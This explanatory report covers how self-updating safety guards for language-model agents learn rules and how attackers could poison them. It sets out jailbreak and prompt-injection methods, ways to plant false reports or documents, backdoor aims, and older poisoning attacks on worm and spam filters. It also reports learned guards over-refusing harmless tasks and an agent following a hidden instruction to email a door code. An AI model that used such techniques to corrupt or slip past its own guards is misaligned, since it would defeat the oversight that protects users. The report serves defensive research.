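# Poisoning the Rules That Self-Updating AI Guards Learn

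## What is a self-updating guard, and how could its rules be poisoned?

A guard is a system that decides whether an AI model may answer a request, show an answer or carry out an action. Companies that build products on large language models often run one beside the main model, because safety training does not make the model refuse every harmful request and retraining a large model is expensive. The guard is usually a much smaller model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which labels each request safe or unsafe. Requests labeled safe go to the main model, and the rest are refused. If the main model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as an email account or a bank's payment system, a guard may also check the agent's actions before they run.

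A self-updating guard changes its own rules, examples or weights after deployment, using material it receives or collects. Most other guards stay fixed until their developers release a new version. Anyone who can get text into the material a self-updating guard learns from has some influence over what it later blocks or allows, and an attacker can exploit that deliberately.

Researchers measure two ways a guard can fail. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed despite the guard, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Neither figure means much alone, since a guard that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that the amount of text the target model generates during a test can change the measured attack success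 rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench is a set of 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them in text and the rest involving images. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 explicitly malicious agent tasks (440 with variants) in 11 categories of harm, each with a harmless counterpart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent ordinary office, Slack, travel and banking tasks in which the material it reads contains an attacker's text. It had 97 tasks and 629 security tests at release, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of task and attack.

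### Why designers want guards that update

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to get around a model's safety restrictions. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fixed guard stops a jailbreaker who keeps trying. They used AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that queries the defended system and rewrites its prompts based on the replies, up to a set number of queries. On the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack succeeded for 98.00% of HarmBench behaviors with no guard and 97.92% with Llama Guard 3.

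The same guard worked well against fixed requests. When the researchers put HarmBench's harmful requests to the model directly, Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate from 25.94% to 2.81%. But it only slightly delayed the adaptive attacker. In one run over 100 behaviors, the median jailbreak took four rounds of rewriting with the guard and three without it.

Those figures are the worst case in the test. Two other models resisted AutoDAN-Turbo much better on their own, and the guard lowered the attack's success from 30.31% to 29.25% on GLM-5.2 and from 19.38% to 16.56% on Kimi K3. Against a second adaptive attack, X-Teaming, the guard nearly halved success on Kimi K3, from 28.13% to 15.58%. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a guard against prompts that AutoDAN-Turbo had already developed against the unguarded model, and Llama Guard 3 lowered their success from 88.4% to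 67.2%. The protected models differ between the two papers, so the results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a good part of the guard's failure comes from the attacker's chance to practice on it.

Le and colleagues were arguing for their own updating defense, SED, which held AutoDAN-Turbo to 17.82% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their argument, which does not depend on that number, is that an adaptive attacker gets information from every refusal, while a fixed guard keeps nothing from the attacks it has seen.

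Speed is another reason to let a guard update itself. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Sangfor Technologies, which sells a guard to businesses, used to discover each new attack, triage it, label fresh data, then retrain and redeploy the guard. This took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and the team handled three or four threats a month. The automated system that has done most of this work since April 2026 adapts in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort.

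A guard also has to fit the place where it works, and no developer can write down every local rule in advance. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one coworker passing information to another. This is normal for routine coordination, but it may be a privacy breach if the information concerns a client's insurance and the colleague has no clear need to know it. A guard with one general definition of harm will be too lax in some offices and too strict in others.

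### What the guard changes

Self-updating guards differ in where they store what they learn. Some store it in their weights, the numbers inside a model that are set by training. Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guard trains on roughly 4,000 synthetic examples for each new threat. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies another such system, Rapid Response, which Anthropic has adopted in its production safeguards. When a new jailbreak gets past a Rapid Response guard, a language model writes variants of the jailbreak, and the guard trains on them.

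Other guards store cases instead of changing their weights. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of known jailbreak prompts and scores each new request by its similarity to the three closest entries. It also stores short summaries of attack strategies.

The third possibility is to write rules in ordinary language. LiSA keeps its underlying guard fixed but adds to a set of written policies, such as one that allows even people in confidential professions to share public information. SED and Membrane, Choi and colleagues' system, also write rules. Membrane records each blocking condition alongside similar requests that the guard should let through. A policy memory is a store of written rules or cases that a guard searches when it makes a decision.

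According to Ming and colleagues, a guard that stores cases must meet an attack before it can store it, and then recognizes variants poorly. They also object that an attack in a truly new form matches none of a guard's written rules. Retraining can generalize further, but it spreads what the guard learns through the model's weights, where nobody can simply look it up, whereas an engineer can read a written rule and delete it.

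### The learning channel

The learning channel is the whole path from outside material to an active rule. It has six steps, which a hypothetical example illustrates.

A letting agency runs an AI assistant that reads the office inbox and can email door codes to tenants and tradespeople. A stranger emails to ask about a flat and includes a hidden instruction to send them the flat's door code, and the assistant sends it.

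1. Source: the system now holds a record of the episode, with the stranger's email, the assistant's steps and the message that gave away the code.
2. Admission: a write gate, the check that decides whether an episode, report or proposed rule may enter the policy memory, examines the record. In this office the gate is a second language model acting as a judge, and it correctly labels the episode harmful.
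3. Rule writing: a language model turns the record into a general rule. A good rule would forbid sending door codes because an incoming email contains an instruction to do so. The model writes that the assistant must never send door codes by email.
4. Storage: the rule goes into the policy memory, where the system may merge it with an older rule about keys.
5. Retrieval: three weeks later the office manager asks the assistant to email a code to the plumber. The guard searches the memory for the rules closest in meaning to this request, and the rule about door codes comes up.
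6. Use: the guard applies the rule and refuses the manager's request.

The agency now has an over-broad rule that blocks the attack it came from and also legitimate requests that resemble that attack. The incident was real, the judge was right about it, and no step in the chain obviously failed.

Outside text enters at the first step, and both the judge and the rule-writing model read the stranger's own words. By the time the rule is stored, those words may be gone, leaving only a sentence the system wrote. Outside text can enter again at retrieval, since the wording of a request affects which rules the search returns. The path is shorter in a guard that changes its weights. It produces training examples where the agency's guard wrote a rule, and a training run replaces storage. There is no search step, because the new weights affect every request.

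The trick in the stranger's email is a prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an AI reads to get the AI to follow it as an instruction. It works because language models operate on text alone and, as Debenedetti and colleagues explain, have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The judge and the rule-writing model are also language models, so in principle they share this weakness.

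Poisoning means planting material in what a system learns from, so that it learns something the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives the standard, narrower definition, which places poisoning in the training stage and treats attacks on a deployed model as a separate class. That division does not fit a guard that keeps learning while it serves users, because someone with only ordinary access to the live product may be able to reach the material it learns from.

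One safeguard is to track provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and through which channel it arrived. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of systems that update themselves, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) include provenance among the attributes that an update can damage. They stress that stored material that was harmless at first can become unsafe when a system reuses it with more authority, or in more situations, than the original circumstances justified. At the letting agency, an accurate record of one email has become a standing order for the whole office, and without its provenance nobody who reads the order can tell that it came from a stranger's message.

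### What an attacker can reach

The least demanding route is to cause an incident and let the guard learn from it. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, study an attacker who does this without touching the policy memory. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent will read, the agent follows it, and the guard writes its own rule about what happened. The attack fails if the agent ignores the instruction, because there is then no harmful episode for the guard to learn from. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who targets Rapid Response by submitting jailbreaks that the system will collect as training material. The system will collect them only if they still work as jailbreaks.

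A second kind of attacker files false reports. LiSA learns from users' reports that the guard made a wrong decision. Kim and colleagues expect some of these reports to be mistaken even when everyone is honest, because users disagree, blame the wrong cause or report a preference as a safety problem. A deliberately false report can look much like an honest mistake. Sangfor also takes feedback from clients, but a human security team confirms each new threat and supplies at least 30 examples before training starts.

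When a guard gathers its own source material, an attacker can reach it by publishing a document. GuardrailAgent searches regularly, such as weekly or monthly, for public jailbreak datasets and new research papers. It picks datasets by their descriptions and signs of popularity, finds papers by title and abstract, and summarizes them automatically. Chang and colleagues present the absence of human intervention as a strength. It does help the guard keep up with new attacks, but it also lets authors unknown to the company contribute to the guard's knowledge. Sangfor also draws on preprints and security forums, but its staff choose what to use.

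The most powerful attacker writes directly to the store. This requires a break-in, a carelessly granted permission or a memory that several parties share. An attacker with this access doesn't need to fool a judge or a rule-writing model, so results from such attacks are weak evidence of how well admission and rule writing resist poisoning.

### What an attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on a system's availability from attacks on its integrity. An availability attack makes a guard refuse legitimate requests, and an integrity attack makes it allow what it should block.

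General over-refusal is the least targeted aim. A guard that turns away a large share of honest users is useless as a product. Huang and colleagues point out that the operator may respond by making the guard less sensitive across the board, which lets more real jailbreaks through. An availability attack can therefore weaken security without teaching the guard to permit anything.

A narrower attack makes the guard refuse one subject, such as molecular biology, or any request that mentions a certain company. The second version would suit a competitor, because the assistant would stop answering customers who mention the company. Narrow attacks are harder to notice. The overall false refusal rate barely changes if the blocked topic is a small part of the traffic, and a test that only replays old attacks won't reveal the problem, because the guard still blocks them all.

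People who worry about a guard usually have in mind an attacker who wants it to permit harm. The attacker may want the guard to stop blocking a whole category of requests, or to allow harmful requests only when they contain a feature the attacker has chosen, which is called a backdoor. This is the harder aim for someone who can only cause incidents, because the guard receives everything they contribute labeled as an attack, and the obvious lesson from an attack is to refuse more. User reports are a more direct route, because LiSA stores rules that recommend allowing requests as well as rules that recommend refusing them, and it builds the permissive rules from complaints about wrongful refusals.

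## How does a guard turn an observed attack into a rule?

SED, Le and colleagues' updating defense, starts with an empty policy memory and writes a rule only after an attack has worked. It adds the rules to the agent's own instructions. Most of the tests had no second model to block requests, so the agent had to apply the rules itself.

### From a harmful episode to a policy

When the agent finishes a task, a language model acting as judge reads the user's request, every action the agent took and everything its tools returned. It labels the episode harmful or harmless. If the episode is harmful, the judge also records what harm resulted, how the agent went wrong and which passage shows it. In the experiments, the judge was the same model as the agent, called separately, and had no access to the benchmark's labels. Le and colleagues think a stronger judge could improve the results but did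 not test one.

Another model call, the synthesizer, turns this record into at most three policies. Each policy has six parts: a name, a description of the weakness, a scope stating when it applies, conditions to detect, responses to make, and a note on how the original harm occurred. The synthesizer wrote one policy after the agent reworded encyclopedia paragraphs to hint, without evidence, that a political campaign had colluded with a foreign power. It applies to any request to add an unsupported insinuation to a text. One detection condition is that the insinuation targets a real person or organization, and the responses are to refuse and to offer a neutral rewording. SED retrieved this policy 77 times and counted 73 of those uses as successes.

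The synthesizer's instructions depend on where the attack came from. If a user asked for something harmful, the policy should make the agent refuse. If the attack came from a document or a tool, the policy should make the agent ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task. If the agent refused in both cases, anyone who could plant an instruction in a document could stop the agent from working on that document.

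An organizer then files each new policy in a tree, where a parent is a general rule and its children are more specific ones. It compares the new policy's name with the names already in the tree. If the best match scores below 0.55, the policy becomes a new top-level rule. Otherwise a language model chooses one of four operations:

- Merge folds a redundant policy into an existing one.
- Promote makes a more general policy the parent of an existing one.
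- Add starts a new top-level rule.
- Group puts the policy beside related ones and, if necessary, rewrites their shared parent to cover them all.

Grouping can make a rule broader than any of the incidents behind it. This is deliberate, because the agent applies parent rules directly and may catch a variant that none of the child rules describes. But a parent rule can become too broad, and SED does not test new rules on legitimate requests before using them. It does revise a policy whose success rate falls below 40%, once it has retrieved that policy at least five times.

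Before the agent begins its next task, the retriever compares the user's request, x, with the text of each policy, p. An embedding model, φ, converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

s(x, p) = cos(φ(x), φ(text of p))

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The retriever takes the three highest-scoring policies, with no more than two from the same family, and adds the nearest parent of each. These all go into the agent's prompt as mandatory rules. Under the prompt's fixed introduction, the agent should apply a rule only if the request is within its scope and the harmful content is actually present. Suspicious framing, such as role-play or urgency, is not enough for a refusal.

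The search uses the user's request because the agent has not yet opened the email or file that may contain an attack. A policy learned from an instruction hidden in a bill can therefore come up whenever a user asks the agent to pay a bill, whether or not that bill is safe. The agent gets the warning before it opens the bill, but a badly written policy will also come up for the honest requests most like the one the attacker exploited.

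### How well SED worked

On AgentDojo, SED cut the share of hidden instructions that achieved the attacker's goal from 49.0% to 0.42%. The best competing defense, DRIFT, which checks each tool call against limits derived from the user's task, let through 3.69%. With SED, the agent completed 87.88% of users' tasks under attack, up from 44.36%, and its success rate on tasks without attacks stayed at 89.69%.

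AgentDojo has a little over 900 combinations of task and attack, so 0.42% is about four successful attacks. SED learns only from episodes its judge labels harmful, so a handful of such episodes was probably enough to make its memory effective. The benchmark may have made this easier than it would be in practice. In the transcripts that Le and colleagues published from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, the attacker's instructions differ but the text around them is almost identical.

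SED did less well on DTap, a benchmark that includes agents for customer records, office workflows and coding. Hidden instructions still succeeded in 19–26% of cases, down from 79–90%. In one failure, the agent sent customer feedback to an outside address even though its prompt contained a relevant policy.

Much of the protection came from storing successful attacks and showing them to the agent, which lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.00% to 42.27%. Turning the attacks into policies lowered it further to 28.12%, and arranging the policies in a tree lowered it to 17.82%. Le and colleagues also tested GuardAgent, which uses a model to check each action against a fixed safety specification. GuardAgent let 87.80% of the attacks succeed with the same base model as SED, so having that model check each action does not explain SED's results.

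The researchers tested how learned policies affect legitimate users by giving the agent a frozen set of 14 policies, which SED had learned from 11 harmful episodes in AgentHarm. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, refusals rose from 0% to 5.1% and the agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of these tasks reach a legitimate goal through a step that looks harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge mistakenly labeled such episodes harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar harmless tasks, even though no attacker took part in the test.

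Continued learning adds protection. In a run of X-Teaming against an agent built on GLM-5.2, 23.4% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 13.4% with a memory frozen after the first 100 behaviors, and 9.4% with a memory that kept learning. Freezing the memory at that point would have kept about 70% of the protection that continued learning gave, and later attacks could not have changed the memory.

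### Storing the exception with the rule

Choi and colleagues' Membrane is a separate guard that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model receives it. Each entry in its memory, called a cell, lists the conditions for blocking a request and, to keep the rule from being too broad, similar requests to allow. For example, a cell might block requests that use a fictional or academic pretext to get practical details about weapons but allow a request to brainstorm defensive safety procedures, even though the two kinds of request share much of their vocabulary.

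A cell also records the attacker's strategy, the action requested and the harm intended. Membrane chooses the strategy from eight named families, such as persuasion or encoding the request, and a ninth category for anything else. Persuasive requests for ivory-trafficking locations and for a hateful email fall under the same strategy. Choi and colleagues reason that attackers mostly recombine a limited set of techniques, so a rule about a technique should cover more attacks than a rule about a topic.

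Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and the other similar but harmless. A language model called the planner receives the guard's decision, a verdict on whether it was correct, and the most similar cells in memory. It can create a cell, update one, delete one that misled the guard, or do nothing. If the guard refused a harmless request, the planner can call for a wider exception in an existing cell. Unlike SED, Membrane can also learn from an attack that the guard blocked.

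A second language model, the writer, drafts the cell. Ordinary code then rejects drafts that lack required fields, nearly duplicate an existing cell or would push the memory past its limit of 200 cells. Prompt injection cannot manipulate this code as it can a language model, but the checks mostly concern form, so a well-formed cell with a bad rule could pass. It would take effect immediately, because Membrane has no trial period for new cells.

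When a request arrives, Membrane first finds the 15 cells closest to it in meaning. A retrieval critic, also a language model, labels each one as applicable, possibly applicable or not applicable. The guard normally receives up to five of the cells the critic has not rejected. But if the critic rejects them all, the guard still receives the two that ranked highest.

When Choi and colleagues stopped pairing attacks with harmless requests, the average false refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm.

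### What Membrane learned while running

Most of Choi and colleagues' tests used a memory frozen after a warm-up period. To measure learning during use, they built a memory from five jailbreak methods, then sent the guard a stream of requests that used a sixth, mixed with harmless counterparts. The guard had to decide on each request before learning from it. A reviewer model from a different model family supplied the verdicts without seeing the benchmark's labels. They withheld each of the six methods in turn on both HarmBench and AgentHarm, which produced 12 streams.

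The researchers scored the guard by F1, which they defined as the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests it refused and the share of harmless requests it allowed. A guard that refuses everything scores zero. Learning clearly improved F1 on 11 of the 12 streams and barely changed it on the other.

False refusals also rose on 11 of the 12 streams. F1 improved most on AgentHarm with PAP, a method that rewrites harmful requests to make them persuasive. The attack success rate on that stream fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while the false refusal rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. False refusals rose much less on HarmBench, where the final rates were between 3.6% and 5.4%. They fell only on the HarmBench stream with FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of a request. The false refusal rate on that stream dropped from 5.0% to 4.8%, and the attack success rate dropped from 15.0% to 0.7%.

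Choi and colleagues attribute the rise to the small warm-up, which left the guard too permissive at first, so that learning then moved it toward the balance that a full warm-up reaches. The final figures fit that explanation, but the guard still more than tripled its refusals of harmless tasks in the PAP stream without anyone trying to poison it. So an operator who sees false refusals rise during a wave of attacks cannot conclude from that alone that someone is tampering with the memory.

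In the experiment, the researchers also gave Membrane the harmless counterpart to every attack. Real attacks arrive without one, so in a live service Membrane would have to write the counterpart itself. Choi and colleagues leave this for future work, and their ablation shows how much Membrane depends on these counterparts.

The harmless requests on HarmBench were not very challenging either. Three annotators rated how harmful a sample of them looked, and the average was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. OR-Bench-Hard is tougher because its harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones. Membrane refused 33.5% of them, fewer than the 56.9% refused by the same guard without its memory but more than Llama Guard 3's 18.7%. Membrane also refused more of AgentHarm's harmless tasks when it used a larger model. Across the six attack settings, it refused 7.4% to 14.0% with Qwen3-8B and 35.2% to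 47.7% with Qwen3-32B.

### Changing the agent's software

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, which revises two parts of the software around an agent: the security policy that the agent reads and a gate that can stop a tool call before it runs. Because the gate acts on the tool call itself, it can stop the call even if the agent misreads or ignores the policy.

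HARD collects failures from a batch of attacks. A language model called the router assigns each failure to the policy or the gate, and a second model, called an evolver, rewrites that part. The failures can include episodes in which the agent did no harm but failed to complete the user's task, so in principle HARD can also learn from excessive caution.

In one test, an attacker had already planted false information in the agent's own memory. Revising both the policy and the gate lowered the attack success rate from 63.9% to 13.9% and raised the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 57.8% to 85.9%. Those figures come from the paper's tables, but its text gives an attack success rate of 6.7%. Revising only the gate lowered the rate to 30.8%, and revising only the policy lowered it to 32.7%.

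The policy sometimes worked better without the gate. Against attacks spread over a long series of requests, the policy alone held the success rate to 4.8%, compared with 12.1% for the two together. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a gate may catch superficial patterns and so put less pressure on the policy evolver to find the general principle.

The rules' effect can also depend heavily on which model rewrites them. When GPT-5.5 rewrote them, the same memory attack succeeded 20.3% of the time, but the agent completed only 7.2% of users' tasks while under attack. It still completed 94.9% of tasks without an attack, so testing it only on ordinary work would not have revealed the problem.

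### Writing the rules before deployment

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that writes its rules from a fixed dataset of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 benign examples. A language model first makes the harmful examples more deceptive, for instance by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps. For each attack, the system then finds the three most similar benign examples and writes a prohibition with an exemption.

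SafeHarbor arranges these rules in a tree of similar attacks. To decide whether an attack needs a new rule, it calculates how much the attack would change the entropy of the nearest group, a measure of how its members' similarities to the group's center are distributed:

ΔI = H(group with the new attack) − H(group)

If ΔI exceeds a set threshold, the attack gets its own rule. Otherwise, a language model refines the closest existing rule. An attack unlike any existing group starts a new group.

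With SafeHarbor, GPT-4o refused 93.2% of AgentHarm's harmful requests and 25.0% of its harmless ones. With no defense, it refused 58.0% and 50.0%. SafeHarbor's exemptions seem to account for much of its low refusal rate on harmless requests. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, removing them raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.1% to 25.0%, while refusals of harmful requests rose only from 89.2% to 94.3%. Together with Membrane's ablation, this is good evidence that a guard should learn what to allow as well as what to block.

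SafeHarbor learned its rules before deployment in these tests, so users of the live system could not influence them. An attacker would have to tamper with the dataset or the software that turns it into rules. But the rules also stay fixed while an attacker refines their attacks. In Le and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against SafeHarbor for 93.44% of HarmBench behaviors.

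### Retraining with human confirmation

A guard that learns by retraining risks becoming stricter about everything. Choi and colleagues tested for this by training Qwen3-8B on the same small set of paired requests that Membrane used. On HarmBench streams with an unseen attack, the two systems had similar average F1 scores, 88.9 for the retrained guard and 90.9 for Membrane. But the retrained guard refused 17.5% to 20.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for Membrane.

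The production guard at Sangfor uses much more data and chooses it more carefully. Ming and colleagues designed the process to cover both familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and new kinds of harm in ordinary language, such as help with gambling. To find new kinds of harm, software also scans customer traffic for conversations unusually far in meaning from the guard's training data. When at least 30 of them form a cluster, the security team decides whether the cluster is a new threat, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise.

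Once the team confirms a threat, language models generate roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples stay on the same subject, such as text that discourages gambling, so the guard does not learn to block the whole topic. The system then runs the current guard eight times on each example. It keeps every example the guard gets wrong or answers with low confidence, along with a sample of the easier ones.

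Each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on all the data retained so far, so engineers can discard a bad version without carrying its errors forward. Ming and colleagues use the standard F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocked requests that were harmful. A new version qualifies for deployment if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

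Before these updates, the guard caught 42.58% of harmful requests about gambling and refused 17.79% of harmless ones. After the fourth update, the gambling round, it caught 98.88% and refused 1.50%. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the security team after two failed rounds.

Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation because, they argue, it makes the process hard to poison. They base this argument on the design and report no poisoning experiment. Confirmation should make false reports harder to exploit, but the team does not approve each training example the models then write.

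The table compares the five systems, with Membrane as it ran in the online test.

| System | What it learns from | Who decides that an episode was harmful | What it stores | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SED | Completed episodes in which an attack worked | A language model, the same one as the agent in the tests | Records of harmful episodes and a tree of written policies | No |
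| Membrane | Pairs of harmful and harmless requests | A reviewer model from a different family | Cells with conditions for blocking and allowing | No |
| HARD | Failed episodes from batches of attacks | A language model | A written policy and rules for blocking tool calls | The update process includes no approval step |
| SafeHarbor | A fixed dataset and generated attack variants | The dataset's labels | A tree of prohibitions and exemptions | The rule-writing process includes no approval step |
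| Sangfor's guard | Customer reports, live traffic, internal attack exercises and published attacks | The security team | New model weights and the retained training examples | Yes, the threat, but not each training example |

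## What happened when earlier self-learning security systems were poisoned?

Security software learned rules from attackers' material long before anyone used language models as guards. Between 2006 and 2008, researchers showed that attackers could poison two kinds of this software, worm filters and spam filters. The figures from these studies do not predict how a modern guard would perform, but the filters learned in much the same way. They collected what looked like attacks, worked out what the attacks had in common and blocked whatever matched.

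### How worm filters wrote signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer by exploiting a software flaw. A firewall can stop a known worm by looking for its signature, a pattern of bytes in its network traffic. Analysts used to write signatures by hand, which was too slow for fast-spreading worms, so researchers built programs to write them.

These signature generators first needed a pool of suspicious traffic. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes how several of them collected it. Honeycomb ran simulated decoy machines and treated all traffic sent to them as suspicious. Autograph looked for computers that tried to contact many unused addresses, then collected whatever those computers sent next. Neither method confirmed that the traffic it collected contained a worm.

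The generator then searched the pool for recurring strings of bytes. A third system, Polygraph, was built to detect worms that scramble most of their code in every copy. It relied on the few bytes that a worm can't change without breaking its own attack. One of Polygraph's methods blocked traffic that contained every string the suspicious samples all shared. Another, a Bayes learner, scored each string by how much more often it appeared in suspicious traffic than in normal traffic, and blocked traffic whose total score passed a threshold.

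### Correct labels, wrong lesson

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, misled Polygraph, which learns worm signatures, using only real worms that the system had correctly labeled. The worm's author adds useless strings, called red herrings, to the early copies. Polygraph's first method then writes a signature that requires all of them. When the author drops one red herring, new copies no longer match. Once Polygraph has seen such a copy and corrected the signature, the author drops another.

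Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a signature generator that monitored 1,000 addresses and updated every firewall instantly. A worm that only scrambled its code infected 4,990 machines before a correct signature stopped it. A worm that also carried 400 red herrings, irrelevant features planted for the generator to learn, infected 330,000.

In a simpler version, the author doesn't need to know when the signature changes. Each copy of the worm includes each of α red herrings with probability p. After s samples, about α·p^s red herrings have appeared in every sample and so become part of the signature. A new copy escapes unless it contains all of them, so the expected share that escapes is

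F(s) = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

When each of 400 red herrings appears in a copy with probability 0.995, a signature learned from 100 samples includes about 242 of them, and 70% of new copies escape. Another signature generator, Hamsa, missed only 5% under the same conditions because it stopped adding strings once the signature matched little enough normal traffic.

Red herrings did not work on the Bayes learner, but Newsome and colleagues calculated that a related trick would work. The worm's author picks strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, such as 5%, and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. Those legitimate requests contain all the strings and can score higher than the worm. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm then blocks those requests too, and collecting more samples does not help.

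Perdisci and colleagues attacked the collection step instead. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was harmless traffic collected by accident. In the attack, each copy of the worm traveled with a fake that resembled it but lacked the bytes that made the worm dangerous. The fakes made up only 50% of the pool, yet they kept the researchers' reconstruction of Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures. How well a system tolerates accidental noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands deliberate poisoning.

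### Making a filter block normal traffic

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, tricked Autograph, an automatic signature generator, into writing signatures for legitimate traffic. This is an availability attack that uses the network's own defenses. The researchers made two machines behave like a worm looking for victims, so Autograph treated whatever the machines sent next as suspicious. The machines then sent fragments of ordinary requests for a university web page, and Autograph turned the fragments into signatures that would have blocked real visitors.

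Autograph had a list of patterns it must never use as signatures. To make the attack harder, Chung and Mok filled this list with pieces of the requests they were targeting and of similar requests. In every configuration where the fragments were long enough to form a signature, at least 8 of 10 rounds still produced a signature. Many of the signatures matched every request from the Internet Explorer browser, so the damage would have gone far beyond one page. Chung and Mok replayed recorded attack traffic to Autograph, without the other suspicious traffic a live network would have had.

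Chung and Mok pointed out that checking each new signature against a store of normal traffic does not protect traffic that does not exist yet. If a news site puts the date in its page addresses, an attacker can get the generator to write a signature for next month's pages. The signature matches nothing in the store, so it passes the check, and it starts blocking readers when the pages appear. Their follow-up paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), presented two more attacks that such a check cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

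They traced the weakness to generators that extracted recurring patterns without checking which part of the traffic did the harm. Their analysis suggested that the attack would not work against Vigilante, a system that followed an attack through the program it exploited and blocked only input that would lead to the same break-in. Newsome and colleagues also recommended this approach, although it requires running the vulnerable software, which is harder than watching traffic at a network's edge.

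### Ruining a spam filter with spam

SpamBayes was a popular open-source spam filter that learned from messages labeled spam or legitimate. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an organization retrained it regularly on everyone's incoming mail. They also assumed that the attacker could choose the text of messages but not their headers, and that the attacker's messages were always labeled spam in training.

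SpamBayes first gives each word w a score:

score(w) = S(w) / (S(w) + L(w))

S(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and L(w) is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word that is equally common in both gets a score of 0.5. The filter adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen, then combines the scores that best distinguish spam from legitimate mail into one score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is 0.15 or lower, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

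In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam that contains a long list of ordinary words. When the filter trains on this spam, it raises the spam score of every word on the list, and legitimate mail is full of those words. Nelson and colleagues used a training set of 10,000 messages and a list of 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker's share of the text was much larger than 1%, because the attack messages were so long. At 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

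A focused attack aims at one expected message. A contractor who wants a customer's filter to block a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use. The researchers tested this on 20 target messages, adding 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change the filter's decision on 60% of the targets.

The main defense, Reject On Negative Impact, measured how much damage each message would do before the filter learned from it. It trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new message, and compared the mistakes on 50 others. It did this with five random samples and rejected the message if the damage was too great. On average, each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A cutoff between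 those values caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

The defense could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. These attack messages target an email that has not arrived yet, so testing on old mail may show no harm. Chung and Mok's attack on future web pages gets past a check against stored normal traffic for the same reason.

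Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. Legitimate mail then stayed out of the spam folder, but the filter labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

### How much poison any learner can tolerate

The poisoning rate is the share of the learning material that the attacker controls. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on the rate that a learner can withstand. If its error must stay below e, no learner can in general tolerate a poisoning rate of

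e / (1 + e)

or more. For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%.

Suppose a guard has to learn which of two unusual kinds of request, A and B, to block and which to allow. Out of every 100 honest examples of requests to block, 95 are obvious cases and 5 are of the unusual kind that should be blocked.

- If the guard should block A, it receives 95 obvious examples and 5 of A, and the attacker adds 5 of B.
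- If the guard should block B, it receives 95 obvious examples and 5 of B, and the attacker adds 5 of A.

The guard sees the same 105 examples in both cases, 5 of which (4.8%) come from the attacker. The attacker does the same to the examples of requests to allow, so the guard can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 5%. Gathering more examples in the same proportions does not help, and *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* confirms that the limit holds for any sample size.

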